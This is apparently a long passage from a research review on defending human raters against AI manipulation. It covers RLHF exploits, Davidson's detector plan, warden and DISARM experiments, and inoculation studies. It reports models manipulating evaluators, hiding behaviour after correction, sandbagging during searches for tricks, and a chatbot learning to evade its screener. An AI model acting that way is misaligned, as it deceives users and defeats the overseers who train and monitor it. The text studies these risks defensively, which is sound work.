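FAR AI's essay rates RLHF as having a high risk of exploitation. Human feedback can correct the reward model, but the language model might find new exploits faster than people can fix them, or learn to trick the people giving feedback too.

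A critic replied that people can correct each exploit as it appears. When the language model gives an answer that the reward model overrates, human raters see that answer among their examples and mark it down. Developers then update the reward model so that the exploit no longer earns a high reward. The reward model only has to be reliable on the kinds of answer the language model currently gives. On this view, the main drawback of a reward model with many weaknesses is the expense of the extra human feedback it needs, which companies already have commercial reasons to reduce.

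One of the essay's authors agreed with much of this. In ordinary RLHF, he wrote, the worst result would probably be a model that moved from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but not very dangerous. But he thought RLHF could need an enormous amount of feedback. If raters had to see nearly every exploit before the reward model learned to avoid it, no company could pay for enough ratings. Explicit adversarial training has not made machine-learning systems secure, and he saw no reason to expect the accidental version in RLHF to do better. He also feared that if training rewarded bad behaviour even briefly, later corrections might teach the model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

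He suggested a more cautious procedure. Developers would train the language model for a while, show its new answers to people, and use their ratings to correct the reward model. They would then return the language model to its earlier state and repeat the training with the corrected reward model. The final model would never have been rewarded for the exploits that people had caught. This would need much more human feedback than usual.

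Both sides assume that people recognise an exploit when they see it, and the critic stated this as a condition of his argument. Repeated correction reduces P − H, the gap between the reward model and human judgement, but not H − C, the mistakes in that judgement. If raters approve an answer with a selective quotation, more ratings will teach the reward model to value selective quotation more reliably.

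This gives training a larger role than the third premise allows. A rater who learns to recognise selective quotation protects other people as well as herself, because her ratings help correct a reward model that judges answers no human will read. A model, unlike a population, can be corrected all at once, and a well-taught minority of raters might supply the correction. Their ratings would have to be frequent enough to outweigh those of colleagues who still approve answers that quote selectively.

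Correction also pushes a model towards the tricks that raters miss. Suppose a model could use ten tricks, and raters recognise eight of them. Repeated correction removes those eight, and the model comes to rely on the other two. Teaching raters to recognise a ninth leaves only one, but if that one works well enough, the false approval rate on the model's answers may hardly change. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation made a similar switch once an AI screener blocked its false claims. A test on old examples can't show whether raters would recognise the tricks a model turns to next. The experiments on this question are in "Whether the gains last and carry over to new attacks".

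### Time to reflect and the cost of an attack

In the discussion that followed, another researcher raised a different objection to Dai's argument. People can reason step by step as well as form quick impressions, and they can notice that a conclusion seems wrong and look for the mistake. This ability has worked in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas an image program can fail on a photo almost identical to one it has seen.

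Dai accepted that quick judgement and slow reasoning can check each other, and that people with enough time and friendly company might eventually reach the right conclusions. But he thought this might be true only of a small minority who are especially good at reasoning. Both kinds of thinking can also fail in the same direction, for instance when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He cited Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human persuaders had overcome these checks, and he expected a stronger optimiser to do so more often.

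His examples show that discussion can fail badly, especially when everyone in the group has heard the same message, but not how often it fails for evaluators who can consult independent sources. Elsayed and colleagues' altered photos lost most of their effect when people had time to look, and the effect of AI on political opinions had largely gone after several months. But the participants in the political study may have forgotten the arguments without working out which claims were false. To benefit from reflection, a developer has to have people re-examine a sample of approved answers before it uses the ratings, because any later correction will come after the mistake has shaped the model.

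Partial resistance still makes an attack more expensive. If an evaluator approves 5% of wrong answers, an optimiser needs 20 independent attempts on average to find one that works. At 2.5% it needs 40, and at 0.05% it needs 2,000. At Barnes's rates, with a ten-minute paid conversation for each attempt, those searches would cost about $67, $133 and $6,700. These sums wouldn't stop a company or government with a reason to persuade one important official, and a good predictor would make the search far cheaper. But they might stop someone who wants to mislead thousands of people individually.

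Computer security works on a similar basis. FAR AI's essay notes that most major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious flaws, but that finding one is now beyond most attackers. Raising an evaluator's resistance could help in the same way, provided that each attempt uses up some of the optimiser's resources. Limiting how many versions it can test, or what it can send her, would make persuading her harder still. "The case for helping evaluators during the task" covers these measures.

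## The case for helping evaluators during the task

A rater who has learned about selective quotation still has to remember the lesson, see that it applies and find the missing sentence before her time runs out. Her employer could instead give her software that displays the text around every quotation as she reads. Some researchers think most protection should come from help like this, built into the evaluation procedure. The white lines that OpenAI added to its robot simulation are an example.

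A company can update its evaluators' software for all of them at once, which it cannot do with their training. The software also helps them while they are deciding, so they have less to remember. But it can miss manipulation or raise false alarms, and evaluators can ignore it.

### Searching for tricks before a model uses them

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, drafted a plan for such help in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) and published it the following year. He compares the plan to searching software for security flaws and repairing them, except that the flaws are in human judgement. It has four steps:

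1. In a secure setting, developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of various statements, some true and some false. The developers know which are which, and they let the persuader manipulate people if that works.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques the persuader used, clearly enough for a person to recognise them.
3. Developers train smaller "detector" AIs to spot those techniques.
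4. Developers teach evaluators about the most serious techniques, and the detectors warn evaluators when one appears. Developers can also use the detectors during training, to lower a model's reward for manipulative answers.

Suppose the persuader wins people over by hiding one unsupported step in a long list of sound ones. The analyser would describe this technique, and a detector would learn to highlight unsupported steps. Developers would then retrain the persuader on people who have the detector's help, so it would have to find a new technique. They would repeat the cycle until it stopped finding new techniques, and start again with each new generation of AI. They would release to the public a version of the model without this training, so the detectors would be trained to spot techniques that the released model had never been trained to use.

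The plan therefore tries to answer the objection that a lesson covers only the tricks its authors know about. How well it does so depends on how closely the search resembles real work. Paid volunteers judging statements about science or history might reveal general tricks, but would miss those that work only in a particular job. Davidson prefers to test the people who oversee a system, on claims like those they normally judge, such as a model's explanation of why it wrote code a certain way. Ideally they wouldn't know they were being tested. Occasional planted deceptions would also keep evaluators alert if the system were otherwise almost always honest.

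Davidson doubts that the plan would work for AIs far more intelligent than people, because some of their techniques might be impossible to explain to us. A model could also deliberately perform badly during the search and save its best tricks for later. And some manipulation is visible only when many replies are compared. If a chatbot almost never says anything good about a certain group, each reply may look fine on its own.

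### Techniques that favour the truth

Davidson calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for false claims as for true ones, and asymmetric if it works much better for true ones. A confident tone is close to symmetric, since anyone can adopt it. A calculation that the reader can redo is more asymmetric, because redoing it is likely to expose a false result. If developers rewarded models for using asymmetric techniques, people who changed their minds would more often be right to do so.

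Davidson suggests that a detector could also tell an evaluator how much more often a technique accompanies false claims than true ones. She would combine this with how often answers are wrong in general:

odds of a wrong answer after the warning = odds before it × how many times more often the technique appears in wrong answers

In the first section's example, 30 answers in 100 were wrong, so the odds that an answer was wrong were 3 to 7. If a technique appears three times as often in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds for an answer that uses it are 9 to 7, which makes it 56% likely to be wrong. A warning that an answer uses the technique is therefore useful, but if the evaluator rejected every answer with that warning, 44% of her rejections would be mistakes.

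The figures would also change as models learned to avoid the techniques that detectors flag. Davidson expects an honest persuader to move towards asymmetric techniques, because these would show that it was telling the truth. A dishonest one would imitate them, for example by presenting a worked calculation with a well-hidden error. The plan succeeds only if evaluators and detectors together can distinguish the imitations from genuine uses of these techniques.

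### When a defence reveals the attack

The search might discover techniques that people could misuse, and Davidson accepts that a leak before the defences were ready could do harm. One reader of the proposal thought this risk was serious enough to rule the project out. Criminals, autocrats and advertisers would want a technique that reliably deceives people. Teaching the public to resist it would probably mean revealing it, and it would remain dangerous until everyone had learned to resist it. Other AI systems might learn the technique too. The reader suggested that researchers should perhaps record how hard the techniques were to find and then destroy them.

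This objection has little force against lessons on false dichotomies or selective quotation, which manipulators already use. It matters more for the powerful new techniques the search is designed to find. A detector could flag a secret technique without explaining it, but evaluators would then have to trust a warning they couldn't check.

Like Barnes, the same reader expected evolution to have given people some resistance to tricks that other humans can carry out. If so, the most powerful undiscovered tricks may require superhuman skill. A leaked description of such a trick would then be of limited use to a person working alone, but it could still help someone whose AI was capable of carrying it out.

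### Showing each evaluator less

Evaluators are also harder to manipulate if they see less information at a time, because an optimiser then has fewer possible messages to choose from. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, and William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, explored splitting a problem into small pieces and showing each person only one. If a piece contains no more than 20 yes-or-no facts, there are only about a million possible pieces (2^20). Developers could test people on many of them in advance, or write rules for answering them, whereas a 300-word argument has far more possible versions than anyone could test.

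Davidson mentions a similar precaution for software. A model that designs a whole program has many places to hide a flaw, but hiding a flaw is much harder if the model writes one function at a time, without information about the rest of the program.

Dividing a problem among evaluators works less well when the judgement depends on the whole, as many judgements do. Suppose three evaluators each check one of the chatbot's statements about the investment fund. The first confirms that the fund beat the market in three of the past five years, the second that its fees are low, and the third that its manager is experienced. All three approve, and nobody asks about the other two years. Somebody also has to divide the problem and combine the answers, and evaluators who see only the pieces can't detect mistakes in either step. The method therefore suits a long calculation, whose steps people can check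 separately, better than an essay or a piece of advice.

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* collects other ways to limit contact with a persuasive model. While Davidson relies on detectors, this proposal assumes that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation. Staff would begin with text alone and add images, audio and video later. They would send less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour of conversation. A weaker model might reword the outputs before anyone read them. Only screened employees would talk to a new model. They would have no power to change its code or anyone's access to it, so a model that persuaded one of them would gain little.

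Most of these measures are untested, although limits on length and speed did remove AI's lead over coached debaters. The last measure also shifts part of the problem to whoever has the power to release the model, who must act on what the screened employees report. The proposal assumes that a persuaded employee couldn't persuade colleagues, which may not hold if she writes a favourable report.

### An experiment with a second AI as adviser

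Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested live help with 120 people. Each person made four decisions in conversation with an AI. They chose between two job candidates, picked one of three investment funds, decided between a bold and a safe business plan, and set a coding assistant's access to their files. In two randomly chosen conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it gave honest help.

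Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private notes. The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched, and it could not block messages or see the other model's hidden goal or private reasoning. It was instructed to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure, and to stay silent when it had only a vague suspicion. For example, when the coding assistant asked for access to a participant's whole home directory, the warden pointed out that a website project did not need it.

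The manipulative AI got its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reductions were statistically significant for investments (45 percentage points), file access (39) and business plans (38), but not for hiring (19).

Unlike many experiments on resistance, this one also measured how the warden affected people's response to honest advice. When the AI was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the decision it supported. In the hiring conversations, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for steering. Some of the drop was harmless, because people who refused to give the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send it the file it needed.

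Whether this is a good trade depends on how common manipulation is. If wrongly rejecting good advice does as much harm as a successful manipulation, and the warden's effects stay the same, it improves decisions overall only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. In the experiment, half of them were. If only 1% were, the warden would prevent three to four manipulated decisions in 1,000 conversations and spoil about 85 good ones. The warden would still be worthwhile at that rate if each manipulation did more than about 24 times as much harm as each rejected piece of good advice. That could be true of decisions about access to private files, but probably not of decisions about a chatbot's restaurant suggestions.

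Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 conversations in which other AIs played the decision-makers. Wardens reduced the manipulator's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even the weakest ones reduced it to 13.5%. Telling the AI decision-makers to be sceptical, which is closer to advance preparation, worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. But the simulated decision-makers followed the wardens' advice much more closely than people did, so these results are a poor guide to how the two approaches would compare for humans.

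### A warning that reveals the hidden aim

Smith and colleagues' interface, DISARM, gives people more detail than a warden does. In the experiment from the first section, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about, and the chatbot secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. For instance, it might recommend high-risk decisions to someone who asked about managing money.

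After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each manipulative reply. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, these participants moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those without the interface.

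Smith and colleagues achieved this 78% reduction with information that a real monitor would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan naming the tactic it would use and the hidden aim the tactic would serve. DISARM took its tags and explanations from that plan. The researchers had also tried using a separate language model to identify the tactics and aims from the text alone, but its agreement with two human annotators was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

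The wardens managed without such a plan, perhaps because their task was easier. A warden only had to notice that something was wrong and suggest a response, while the failed classifier had to identify specific tactics and aims. The 78% is therefore best read as what detailed warnings can achieve when they draw on inside knowledge of the manipulator.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the manipulative chatbot, so Smith and colleagues couldn't measure how the warnings would affect people's responses to honest advice. People who saw the warnings rated the chatbot's intentions 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who didn't. The lower rating was correct for this chatbot, but a notice that made people distrust every chatbot would have produced the same result.

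Even after being warned, participants went along with the chatbot without objecting in about 40% of their messages. They challenged what it said in 28% of messages and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who objected less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, although this may be because people who were already hard to persuade objected more. Smith and colleagues suggest that interfaces could help people respond, for example by asking for another point of view or for evidence. They also worry that a protective interface might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment doesn't show how many would otherwise have left.

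### Live warnings compared with a briefing

Neither of these experiments trained people in advance, so neither can show whether live help works better than training. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. It asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten points, the chatbot was instructed to use a manipulative technique, such as flattery, a biased comparison of products or a claim to human memories. After each one, the participant made a choice, usually whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion.

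The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation before they started, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two had a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate AI detected manipulation, the dog barked and showed a short prompt to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Everyone could flag suspicious messages.

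| Group | Steered choices that went the chatbot's way | p-value compared with no help | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 0.073 | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 0.073 | 10.7% |
| Live warning, dismissible | 53.7% | 0.004 | 4.3% |
| Live warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.147 | 0.7% |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the help had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The p-values in the table are corrected for the number of comparisons. Only the dismissible warning had a significant effect. In one choice, half the people without help picked a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its rival, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

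The briefings may still have helped. Compliance fell by about 12 points after each one, roughly two-thirds of the drop with dismissible warnings. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so if a briefing really reduced compliance by ten points, groups of 30 would produce a significant result only about half the time, even without the correction. To detect such an effect four times out of five, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group.

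The experiment also doesn't show that live warnings work better than briefings. The gap between the dismissible warning and either briefing was about six points and was not statistically significant. Even when two kinds of help are equally effective, one can reach significance while the other narrowly misses it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say a larger study could settle the result for briefings either way, and they suggest combining preparation with light warnings.

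Requiring people to write a reply brought no clear benefit. Writing it may have distracted them from the chatbot's message or led them to justify what they already meant to do, but the researchers tested neither explanation. A company that adds compulsory steps to a rater's work shouldn't assume that the extra effort will protect the rater.

### Noticing manipulation without resisting it

Across all five groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. The briefed groups flagged the most. People who received dismissible warnings flagged hardly more than people without help, yet they followed the chatbot least. They may have seen no point in flagging a message they had just been warned about. But when Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked afterwards how much manipulation had been present, this group's average rating was no higher than any other group's.

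Participants also accepted most of the chatbot's suggestions when it used the technique they flagged most often, claiming human feelings or memories. They flagged 14% of these messages but accepted the suggestion 73% of the time. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and accepted 77% of the suggestions. People who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but did not follow the chatbot significantly less.

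When an evaluator's verdicts train a model, resisting persuasion matters more than recognising it. A rater who recognises flattery but approves the answer anyway provides the same training signal as one who never noticed. A quiz that asks raters to name techniques would distinguish between these two raters, even though their verdicts have the same effect on training. The quiz could also understate the value of a warning that changes people's verdicts without making them better at naming techniques.

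### Why general labels do less

A label that says "written by AI" is much cheaper than a monitor. But Gallegos and colleagues tested such labels on messages about public policy and found that the messages remained just as persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). This isn't surprising, because the label is the same whether a message is true or false. Any effect it had would probably be to make people more suspicious of everything. Evaluators also usually know already that they are judging an AI's work. In conversation the label might even backfire, since Tomaino found that people argue less when they think they are talking to a machine.

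A "Sponsored" notice reveals a motive, but in a shopping experiment cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, such notices did not significantly reduce the influence of an assistant that promoted certain products. Fewer than a quarter of the shoppers noticed that the assistant was steering them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product. A notice at the top of the page doesn't show the shopper which comparison is unfair or what the assistant has left out.

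The wardens and DISARM commented on particular messages. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, the manipulator's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only report a risk. They tested this only on AI decision-makers and hope to repeat it with people, but the result fits the idea that a warning helps most when it shows the evaluator what to check.

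### False alarms and familiar warnings

In the Watchdog experiment, participants with dismissible warnings received about 13 each over 28 messages, and about four of these came when the chatbot was supposed to be behaving normally. Some of the messages that triggered those four may have contained unplanned manipulation, but when two of the researchers judged a sample by hand, each found it in only 2% of the supposedly normal messages. Most of the four warnings were therefore probably false alarms. At the same rate, a rater judging 90 sound answers in a day would see about 20 warnings.

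The published results cover only the choices that followed steering, so they don't show whether the warnings also made people decline good suggestions. Someone who turned down everything would have scored perfectly on eight of the ten choices. On the other two, participants chose between named products, and the difference in the hotel choice suggests the warnings did more than make people say no.

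People also stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Computer security research summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation. Interrupting someone mid-task can also make them more likely to disregard the warning. In interviews before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues found that people rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat and called the amount of information overwhelming. The final version of DISARM interrupts people once, then leaves most of the detail for them to open if they wish.

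All three experiments lasted a single session, while a professional rater might see warnings for months. If many of the warnings turned out to be wrong, she would have good reason to ignore the rest. The number of false alarms therefore affects how long a monitor stays useful, as well as how many good answers raters wrongly reject.

### When the monitor is wrong

A mistaken warning can itself steer an evaluator. In some of Wachowiak and colleagues' honest investment conversations, participants already wanted to avoid the worst possible result, even though another fund had a better expected return. The warden encouraged this preference and described the honest adviser's case for the better fund as possible manipulation. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which mistaken monitors led people away from accurate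 information, and they describe a monitor as a second layer of persuasion. They want independent auditors to examine the monitor as well as the chatbot. They also want the monitor to run on the user's own device, because a company that read every conversation could learn which users are easiest to steer.

A model could also learn to get past the monitor. The manipulative AIs in these experiments were instructed to manipulate people but not trained against the warden, DISARM or the dog. Training could change the results, as it did when Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to get round its screener. The success of weak wardens is encouraging, but they have only been shown to catch a stronger model that has not practised evading them. Davidson's repeated search would supply that practice before release. Debate and AI-written critiques, which "What evaluators can judge when they cannot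 check the answer" covers, also give evaluators live help and face the same danger.

Davidson suggests that people check a random sample of a detector's decisions. This works well for common mistakes. If a detector goes wrong in 1% of cases, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one mistake. If it goes wrong in 0.1% of cases, the chance is less than 10%, yet a million decisions would still include about 1,000 mistakes. A model that had learned to fool the detector could also do so only on the decisions that mattered most.

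## Whether training sharpens judgement or only raises suspicion

After a course on manipulation, an evaluator might reject more wrong answers because she has become better at seeing what is wrong with them, or because she rejects more answers of every kind, as the evaluator did after Training B in the first section. Many published tests of inoculation, including the trial of *Bad News* by Basol and colleagues, cannot separate these explanations because they score people only on misleading items. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it measures only how credible people found misleading content and how likely they said they were to share it. *How to “inoculate” against multimodal misinformation*, a test of a game called *Cat Park*, leaves the effect on real information to future work. Other studies include good items, but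 participants judge whether a post is manipulative rather than whether it is true.

### The reanalysis of the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five published studies. Four had tested *Bad News* and one *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. The 17,867 participants rated true and fake items before and after playing one of these games, playing *Tetris* or doing nothing. The original researchers had not always used the ratings of true items. Basol and colleagues, for example, collected ratings of three true posts but did not report them.

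Participants had rated each item on a seven-point scale. Any point on the scale can serve as the line between believing an item and rejecting it, so the ratings yield a series of hit rates and false alarm rates (the share of fake items that people believed). Plotting these rates against each other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures discrimination. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item has a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't depend on the assumption of two equally wide bell curves.

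For response bias, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used an index called B″D. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

It runs from −1 for someone who believes everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything. The table gives the average changes from before to after, in standard deviations.

| | Played *Bad News* or *Go Viral!* | Played *Tetris* or nothing | Difference |
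|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.606) |
| Response bias (B″D) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.012) |

People who played the inoculation games became clearly more suspicious than the control groups, but their discrimination did not improve significantly more.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham explain that training can reduce belief in fake items more than belief in true ones without improving judgement. Earlier researchers had noticed this difference and taken it as a sign of better judgement. Because the curve bends, an increase in suspicion alone can lower the two rates by different amounts. Training B reduced the evaluator's false approval rate by 30 percentage points and her hit rate by only 23, yet she was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

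The choice of true items also matters. In the 2019 study of *Bad News* players, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the study had only two true items: that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players already rated these at 6.1 out of 7 on average, and a short game was unlikely to make them doubt such widely reported news. The fake items, such as a claim that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*, were easier to doubt. Basol and colleagues used true items, such as a report of low television ratings for the Super Bowl, that were about as obscure as the fake ones. In their experiment, the AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75 among *Bad News* players and from 0.70 to 0.71 among *Tetris* players, and neither change was significant.

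Judgement can also appear to improve because the later test has easier items. *Go Viral!* players discriminated better a week after the game than before it, but so did people who had played *Tetris*. The follow-up test used new items, which were probably easier.

In replications that avoided some of these weaknesses, Graham and colleagues had 353 Canadian students rate the truth of 24 false posts and eight true ones. Among *Bad News* players, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for the false posts and 0.51 for the true ones. The AUC did not change, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect by about eight to one. However, one of the four student teams found a slightly larger drop for false posts.

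### How far the reanalysis goes

The reanalysis found no significant improvement in discrimination, but this does not show that none occurred. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.08 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which includes both no benefit and a worthwhile one. Many of the tests had only two or three true items per person, so each person's AUC was a very rough measurement.

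B″D can also rise when training helps. In the first section's example, Training A improved the evaluator's judgement without making her reject any more right answers, but it would still raise her B″D from −0.80 to −0.38 because she now approves fewer answers overall. Similarly, in the 2019 study, belief in the fake items fell while belief in the true ones barely changed. The sign of harm is a falling hit rate, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found in most of the datasets they examined.

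Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe two ways a game could make people more suspicious. Players might see the same evidence as before but demand more of it before they believe an item, or true and fake items might both start to look less true to them. The second change could happen if players began to see manipulative techniques that weren't there, or if they correctly spotted techniques that honest sources also use. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite research showing that reputable American newspapers gave highly polarised coverage of COVID-19, and polarisation is one of the techniques that *Bad News* teaches people to distrust.

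The test itself might make participants more suspicious. In Basol and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the 21 posts were fake, so a participant who gradually noticed this had good reason to become more suspicious. But *Tetris* players rated the same posts and did not become significantly more suspicious, and *Go Viral!* raised suspicion even though its tests had equal numbers of true and fake items.

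Trainers of AI raters can guard against both changes. They can use practice cases with the same share of wrong answers as the real work. They can also include good answers that have the features they warn about, as the trainer did in the example about quotations. A correct answer may express alarm because the situation is alarming, or present only two options because there are only two.

### The meta-analysis of 33 experiments

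Proponents of inoculation, including Lewandowsky and van der Linden, answered with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos consistently improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general.

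A consistent improvement may still be modest, as it was for judgements of trustworthiness in the video experiments.

The two analyses differ in at least three ways that could explain their opposite conclusions:

- **Format.** Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked only at games, while Simchon and colleagues also included videos. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Simchon and colleagues found an improvement for games too.
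- **Items.** The video experiments compared manipulative posts with neutral ones, and people who have just learned a technique have a visible feature to look for. Obscure true and fake headlines may differ much less on the surface.
- **Calculation.** Modirrousta-Galian and Higham worked out an AUC for each participant and then compared averages. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates results at several levels together and usually gives less weight to noisy ones. With more data as well, they had a better chance of detecting a small improvement.

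Stafford finds the larger analysis rigorous, citing its open data and preregistration, and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still has doubts because all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake items that were unrealistically easy to recognise, running more of them would not remove it. He therefore does not treat them as 33 times as much evidence as a single contrary study from another group.

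Independent evidence is less favourable. Graham and colleagues collected their own data and found no improvement. *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) used a larger set of true and fake items that had circulated online. It found that *Bad News* affected neither how well participants distinguished true items from fake ones nor their response bias. An Indian study found a considerable improvement after the game, but it had no control group and used different headlines before and after.

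Inoculation most likely sharpens judgement when misleading items carry recognisable signs, and does little otherwise. This makes it less useful to evaluators of optimised outputs, because training a model on human approval tends to remove the signs that evaluators recognise.

### Recognising a technique and judging the truth

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports a more direct test of this gap, in five studies with 7,286 participants. A video about emotional manipulation made people better at telling highly emotional headlines from less emotional ones, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the studies as a sign that recognising a tactic may not improve judgement.

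Truth judgements improved only when the researchers combined the lesson with an accuracy prompt, which briefly draws people's attention to whether content is accurate. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers suggest that people on social media tend to overlook accuracy. They may notice that a headline is trying to frighten them without asking whether it is true.

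Paid raters are often told to judge accuracy, so the lesson might work better for them even without a reminder. But they may also have to judge tone, length and helpfulness, and with so many criteria they can overlook correctness. A company could put a question such as "Is the main claim correct, and how do you know?" beside the approval button. This would cost little, but the result for headlines may not carry over to long AI answers.

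A reminder also doesn't give raters any knowledge. It can prompt a rater to check a drug dose, but it won't help if she has nowhere to look the dose up.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* shows that even a lesson focused on accuracy can bring only a small, narrow benefit. Participants judged true and false statements, some supporting climate action and some arguing for delay. The accuracy lesson improved their judgement of false statements in favour of delay by 0.11 standard deviations. It made no detectable difference to their judgement of the other three kinds, so they did not become noticeably harsher towards true statements.

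Practice with feedback may do more to sharpen judgement. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that adding feedback exercises to inoculation games improved people's discernment. Feedback shows learners when they have been too suspicious as well as when they have been too trusting, which a lesson with only manipulative examples cannot do.

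The learner's role may matter too. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three randomised trials, with 2,326 people, of a game called *Bad Vaxx*. Players spread vaccine misinformation in one version and fight it in the other. Both versions made players better at distinguishing vaccine misinformation from other content, but players who fought it gained more. A trainer who plans to have raters write misleading answers should compare that exercise with one in which raters expose misleading answers.

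### Spillover to true information

Other kinds of intervention can also make people suspicious of true information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading content on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Hoes and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2024 with prominent measures against misinformation, including fact-checking and media-literacy tips. By Stafford's summary, people became more sceptical in general but no better at telling true from false. The measures did correct some false beliefs, so they would have seemed successful in a study that measured only belief in false claims.

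Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. Someone who believes that 5G masts cause COVID-19 might vandalise a mast, but someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may go unvaccinated and endanger other people. The harms can be just as uneven in AI evaluation. An overseer who halts a harmless file transfer causes a delay, but one who dismisses a correct report of a security breach may let an intruder carry on.

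These experiments tested warnings and tips about information in general. More specific help may cause less distrust of reliable information, because it gives people a reason to doubt only particular items. But the wardens in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment commented on individual messages and still made people somewhat less willing to follow honest advice.

### What a reward model could learn from suspicious raters

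None of these studies trained a reward model on ratings from people who had taken a lesson, so the effects described here are inferred from how reward models learn.

Suspicion that falls equally on every answer may do little harm if raters compare answers in pairs. A common type of reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and treats the chance that a rater prefers A as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

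A rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. If suspicion leads her to score both answers two points lower, the difference stays the same and so does her choice.

Separate verdicts of "approve" or "reject" are more vulnerable, especially when the model can avoid committing itself. Suppose raters approve 60% of hedged replies, such as "It depends on your circumstances, so consult an expert". If the model gives a direct answer that has a chance q of being right, its chance of approval is

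q × hit rate + (1 − q) × false approval rate

A model optimised for these raters will answer directly when this figure is above 60% and hedge when it is below. It switches at very different points with the rates from the first section's example.

| Raters | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Direct answers earn more approval when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
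| Before training | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| After Training A | 90% | 20% | 57% |
| After Training B | 67% | 20% | 85% |

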